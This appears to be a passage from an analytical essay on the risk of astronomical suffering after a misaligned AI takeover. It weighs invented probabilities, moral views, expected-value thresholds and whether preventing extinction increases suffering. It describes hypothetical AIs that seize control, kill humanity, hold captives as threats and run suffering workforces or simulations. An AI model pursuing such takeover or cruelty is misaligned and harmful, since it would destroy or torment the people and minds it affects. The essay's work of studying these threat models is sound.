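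*P* ≤ *k*₁*s*₁*d*₁ + *k*₂*s*₂*d*₂ + *k*₃*s*₃*d*₃ + …

The figures in this table are invented. They show how the sum behaves and are not estimates.

| Route | Beings kept or made | Severe treatment | It lasts | Product | What the waste argument lowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds built as workers | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% | Severity, if pain slows the work |
| Minds simulated for research | 40% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% | Duration, as useful questions run out |
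| Captives held to threaten another agent | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% | Keeping them, if there is nobody to threaten |
| A final goal about people | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | Nothing, if the goal requires suffering |

The products add up to 1.8%. This is the most that *P* could be, because the sum counts twice any future in which an AI both builds suffering workers and runs simulations. If the routes were independent, *P* would be 1.79%. If the three smaller routes occurred only in takeovers where the first also occurred, *P* would be 1%.

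The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that several unlikely routes can add up, because an AI needs to find only one plan that serves its goal and involves vast suffering. It also cites evidence that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, and sometimes rate it below the chance of one of those things alone. This is like thinking a traveller is more likely to be going to Paris than to France.

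Each route to suffering requires several conditions to hold together, and its probability falls quickly as the number of conditions grows. If a route needs ten conditions and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the route has about an 11% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the route has about a 0.1% chance. Even a long list of such routes may have a small total probability, since a hundred routes with a one-in-a-million chance each have a combined chance of at most one in ten thousand. Splitting one route into five more detailed versions doesn't increase the total.

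The sum also does not distinguish between the suffering of a few thousand captives and that of 10^25 workers, so the number of victims has to be included later, as part of severity.

### Where the waste argument enters

The table omits the route many people imagine first, in which an AI torments people for no purpose. Someone who gave that route 2% would have a total of up to 3.8%. The waste argument removes almost all of that 2%, which is its largest effect. On the other routes, it lowers one factor or another by an amount that depends on what the AI could use instead.

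In the case of forced labour by living people, an AI might have a 20% chance of needing human workers and a 50% chance of treating them terribly if it did. It would stop using them once it had robots, so the chance that the labour then lasted for generations might be only 0.1%. The product is 0.01%, which hardly affects the total. But the people it no longer needed might die, so replacing them with robots makes their long-term suffering less likely and extinction more likely.

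Human extinction would not rule out suffering among minds that the AI makes for itself, because it could kill everyone and still start a suffering workforce the following year. The argument implies that severe treatment of those workers is less likely only if pain makes them less productive, and more likely if pain helps them learn. It also implies that simulations are less likely to be sentient, because the AI would favour coarse models.

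It lowers the chance that the AI keeps anyone as a hostage, unless a rival cares about them. It has no effect on an AI that wants suffering for its own sake.

The estimate of *P* also depends on confidence in the argument. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the argument holds on every route, and thinks *P* is 0.001% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.001% + 0.1 × 2%, or about 0.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance that the argument fails. Evidence about the argument's assumptions could therefore change the estimate a lot, while strengthening the reasoning from those assumptions would barely change it.

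### From probability to priority

If extinction has a 50% chance and a suffering outcome has a 0.1% chance, extinction is 500 times as likely. The suffering outcome then carries more expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) only if it would be more than 500 times as bad as extinction. With the invented total of 1.8%, that threshold falls to about 28 times as bad. The waste argument can raise the threshold by lowering the estimated probability of suffering, but it can't show whether a suffering outcome would be bad enough to exceed it.

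The choice of what to work on depends on how easily each risk can be reduced, as well as on expected harm. Suppose a research project could lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or spend the same money lowering the chance of a suffering outcome by 0.001 points. The second option would be better if the suffering outcome were more than 10 times as bad as extinction, instead of more than 500 times. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the difference in how easily the risks can be reduced could favour work on suffering. It says that steering away from the worst outcomes is arguably easier than making a future with vast happiness and little suffering. It also expects a neglected field to contain some easy improvements that nobody has tried. Both points are plausible, but researchers get almost no feedback on whether their work lowers the chance of a suffering outcome, and a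 mistake could raise it.

### How moral views set the ratio

A permanent takeover by a misaligned AI deprives humanity of the future it would have had. Let *H* be the value of that future and *S* the badness of the suffering the AI causes. Extinction loses *H*, while a suffering outcome loses *H* and adds *S*. Leaving aside the deaths of people now alive, the suffering outcome is therefore (*H* + *S*)/*H*, or 1 + *S*/*H*, times as bad as extinction.

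Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and they count the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist, so for them *H* could be enormous. If pleasure and pain take equal energy, as Shulman expects, an AI that turned all its resources into torment would do about as much harm as the best possible civilisation would do good, and the ratio would be only 2. If an AI spent a millionth of its resources on suffering workers, the ratio would be 1.000001, so nearly all the badness would come from losing the good future.

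The ratio is very different if humanity would have stayed small. A millionth of the Sun's output could run a workforce of 4 × 10^18 suffering minds, or 400 million for every one of ten billion happy people on Earth. A classical utilitarian who expected people never to leave Earth could therefore worry far more about suffering than about extinction.

Suffering-focused views give suffering more weight than happiness. If the weight is *w*, the ratio becomes 1 + *wS*/*H*, so when *S* equals *H*, it exceeds 500 if *w* is above 499. Knutsson goes further and doesn't regard a lack of new happy lives as a disaster at all, giving the example of a lifeless planet that stays lifeless. Extinction would then be bad mainly because of how people died and what death took from them, and those harms are tiny compared with an astronomical amount of suffering. On other views, no amount of happiness can make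 up for extreme suffering, so no finite ratio describes the comparison.

DiGiovanni defends such views by pointing out that, under classical utilitarianism, a world where vast numbers of people live in constant torment is better than one where everybody flourishes, provided the first world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. But if happiness can never make up for torment, an empty universe is better than a flourishing one in which a single person is in agony. People who find both conclusions unacceptable have to give suffering some weight in between, and they have no agreed method for choosing it.

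Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would still be terrible on these views because everyone alive would die prematurely. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that this would have meant 7.6 billion deaths when it was written, and that even fairly small reductions in the likelihood of extinction could be highly cost-effective.

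For people now alive, how much worse suffering would be than death depends on how long they would suffer. If someone who dies loses 40 good years, and each year of torment is as bad as losing ten good years, the torment would have to last about 2,000 years to be 500 times as bad as death. An AI would have to extend people's lives or copy their minds to reach that.

People who hold person-affecting views disagree about minds that the AI creates. On a strict version, a created mind's agony doesn't count, because the mind would not otherwise have existed and so is no worse off. Many people reject that and think it is bad to create a miserable being, though not bad to fail to create a happy one. If they are right, 10^25 suffering workers count in full while 10^25 missing happy people count for nothing, and the ratio is almost as high as on a suffering-focused view.

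Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction destroys something besides welfare. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes recent arguments that humanity's existence has a value of its own. Counting this value would make extinction worse and so lower the ratio. The ratio would fall furthest for futures in which people survive in torment, because humanity's continued existence would preserve that value. Knutsson objects to accepting real people's agony for something beyond what is good for any individual, and compares it to accepting the misery and death of innocent people for national glory.

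### Tiny chances of vast harms

Multiplying probability by severity can give absurd results when severity has no limit. For example, a stranger tells a woman that he will have 10^25 simulated people tormented unless she hands over her purse. Even if she thinks the chance that he can do it is only one in 10^18, the expected number of victims is ten million. If she still hesitates, he can name a larger number. Many people conclude that something is wrong with a rule that lets tiny chances of vast harms dominate decisions.

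Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has studied alternatives to maximising expected value, partly to test whether that rule puts existential risk above every other cause. The simplest alternative is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. That would protect the woman's purse, but the answer can depend on how people divide up a risk. A hundred routes with a one-in-ten-million chance each would all fall below the threshold, although their combined chance could be one in 100,000. Any threshold should therefore apply to the combined chance.

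A 0.1% risk is not tiny in this sense, since people insure their homes against fires that are about as unlikely in a given year. The objection is more serious when applied to the difference one person can make. If a researcher's career removed one part in 10,000 of a 0.1% risk, it would have one chance in ten million of preventing the outcome. The same proportional reduction in a 50% risk of extinction would have one chance in 20,000. A rule that ignores chances below one in a million would therefore exclude work on suffering but not work on extinction.

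However, a thousand such researchers could together remove a tenth of the 0.1% risk, a reduction of one in 10,000. The threshold makes more sense for a whole field than for one career, because if each researcher applied it alone, all of them would give up, even though their joint project was well above it.

Other departures from expected value would instead give suffering outcomes more weight. A cautious person might weight the worst outcomes more heavily than their probability alone would justify, as people do when they pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

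### Whether preventing extinction increases suffering

A future that contains people may contain much more suffering than one without them. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where a few tickets win a utopia, others win vast happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on how much happiness a person thinks it takes to outweigh suffering. If the future holds 100 times as much happiness as suffering in expectation, someone who requires 10 times as much should want more tickets, and someone who requires 1,000 times as much should not.

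The Center thinks the expected ratio is above one and plausibly quite a bit higher. Some prominent effective altruists (people who look for the most effective ways of doing good) had privately given it a figure of a million to one. The Center rejects that figure, arguing that such confidence would need an enormous amount of evidence because people can't foresee everything that might go wrong.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that efforts to prevent extinction look good or at worst neutral on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They first imagine today's humans and animals spreading through space. Whether that future is good depends on how much small animals matter, because insects far outnumber people. In their rough model, this future is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and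 bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human has about 86 billion neurons and so counts as much as 860,000 insects with 100,000 neurons each under the first rule, but only about 930 under the second.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future agents will want. They argue that such agents will probably value some of the same things we do, or things we are indifferent to, and will very rarely value exactly what we think is bad. Future agents with powerful technology should therefore produce more good than harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that an empty universe might not stay empty, because another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might spread through space instead of us, possibly with worse results.

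In his reply, DiGiovanni accepts much of this for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally, but not for those who give suffering more weight. Well-intentioned agents can cause suffering if they value spreading life. By his calculation, even a one-in-a-million chance of spreading wildlife to a million planets would add about another Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation. He also thinks intense suffering is simpler to produce than anything most people would call a good life, so futures that go partly wrong may contain plenty of intense suffering and few good lives. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues likewise argue that the expected value of preventing extinction could be negative.

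If humans die out, someone else might spread through space. Let *p* be the chance of this, and *x* the ratio of the suffering they would cause to the suffering humans would cause. According to DiGiovanni, human survival reduces expected suffering only if *px* is greater than 1. If *p* is 20%, the others would have to cause more than five times as much suffering as humans.

A pandemic that killed everyone might leave *p* quite low. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would still be there to expand, so *p* would be close to 1, and the question would be whether the AI caused more suffering than people would have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think an uncontrolled AI may be worse in expectation. DiGiovanni very tentatively thinks it would cause slightly less suffering. The waste argument gives his guess some support, but an indifferent AI would also lack the compassion that people sometimes act on.

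The same issue arises for work that prevents takeovers altogether. Let *u* be the chance of a suffering outcome if people stay in control, and use the invented 1.8% for the chance after a takeover. Cutting the chance of a takeover from 20% to 10% then changes the overall chance of a suffering outcome by 0.1 × (*u* − 1.8%). The overall chance falls by 0.08 percentage points if *u* is 1%, and rises by 0.12 points if *u* is 3%. A stronger waste argument lowers the chance of suffering after a takeover, which makes it less likely that preventing a takeover reduces suffering. The billions of deaths that would be prevented are still an overwhelming reason to prevent takeovers.

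Some people reply that humanity should survive for now because it can decide later whether to spread through space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give this argument little weight, even though it would help their conclusion, because indifferent or malicious agents would control most of the worst futures and would choose badly. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same criticism. It concludes that people should put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, and says they should not consider making extinction more likely.

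DiGiovanni also opposes raising the risk of extinction, even for people who think human survival will increase suffering. He argues that trying to do so would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, betray people with other values and perhaps cause a catastrophe that left humanity alive but worse off. People who are unsure which moral view is right have a further reason not to act irreversibly on one of them.

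Knutsson applies the ethics of imposing risks on others to this dispute. Driving a little too fast may be right if a passenger needs urgent treatment to avoid chronic pain, but it would be wrong to endanger pedestrians just to make a passenger's pleasure more intense. He thinks creating a vast, happy civilisation is more like the second case. The beings who might suffer can't consent, and they wouldn't be the ones to benefit, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least don't increase it.

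Knutsson's argument is strongest against expanding for the sake of future happiness. Stopping an AI from killing eight billion people is closer to the drive to the hospital, and Knutsson accepts that involuntary deaths matter as they would in any other disaster. His limit on measures against extinction is hard to apply strictly, because almost anything that keeps people alive could slightly raise the chance of some distant harm. Few people would let everyone die to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in that chance.

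### Measures that reduce both risks

People who disagree about the ratio can still support the same work. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that efforts against extinction often promote peace and international coordination, and also prevent smaller catastrophes that could set the survivors' society on a worse path. Fewer conflicts would mean fewer races to build AI and fewer occasions for threats. Knutsson also recommends improving political institutions and helping victims of wars of aggression defend themselves, which relieves suffering now and makes such wars less rewarding.

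He would also like people to become more compassionate, less vengeful and more concerned for all sentient beings. If developers passed that concern on to an AI, it could be less likely to treat workers and simulated minds severely. But the near-miss curve is a reason for caution, because an AI that cares about minds can be wrong about what is good for them. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore favours safety research aimed specifically at the worst failures, so that an imperfectly aligned AI at least avoids them.

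Some measures reduce one risk but may worsen the other. The Center's example is a disaster shelter, which could save humanity from extinction, but the survivors might rebuild with worse values and more dangerous arms races than today's. Someone worried only about extinction would still build the shelter, while someone also worried about suffering might spend the money on preventing the disaster instead.
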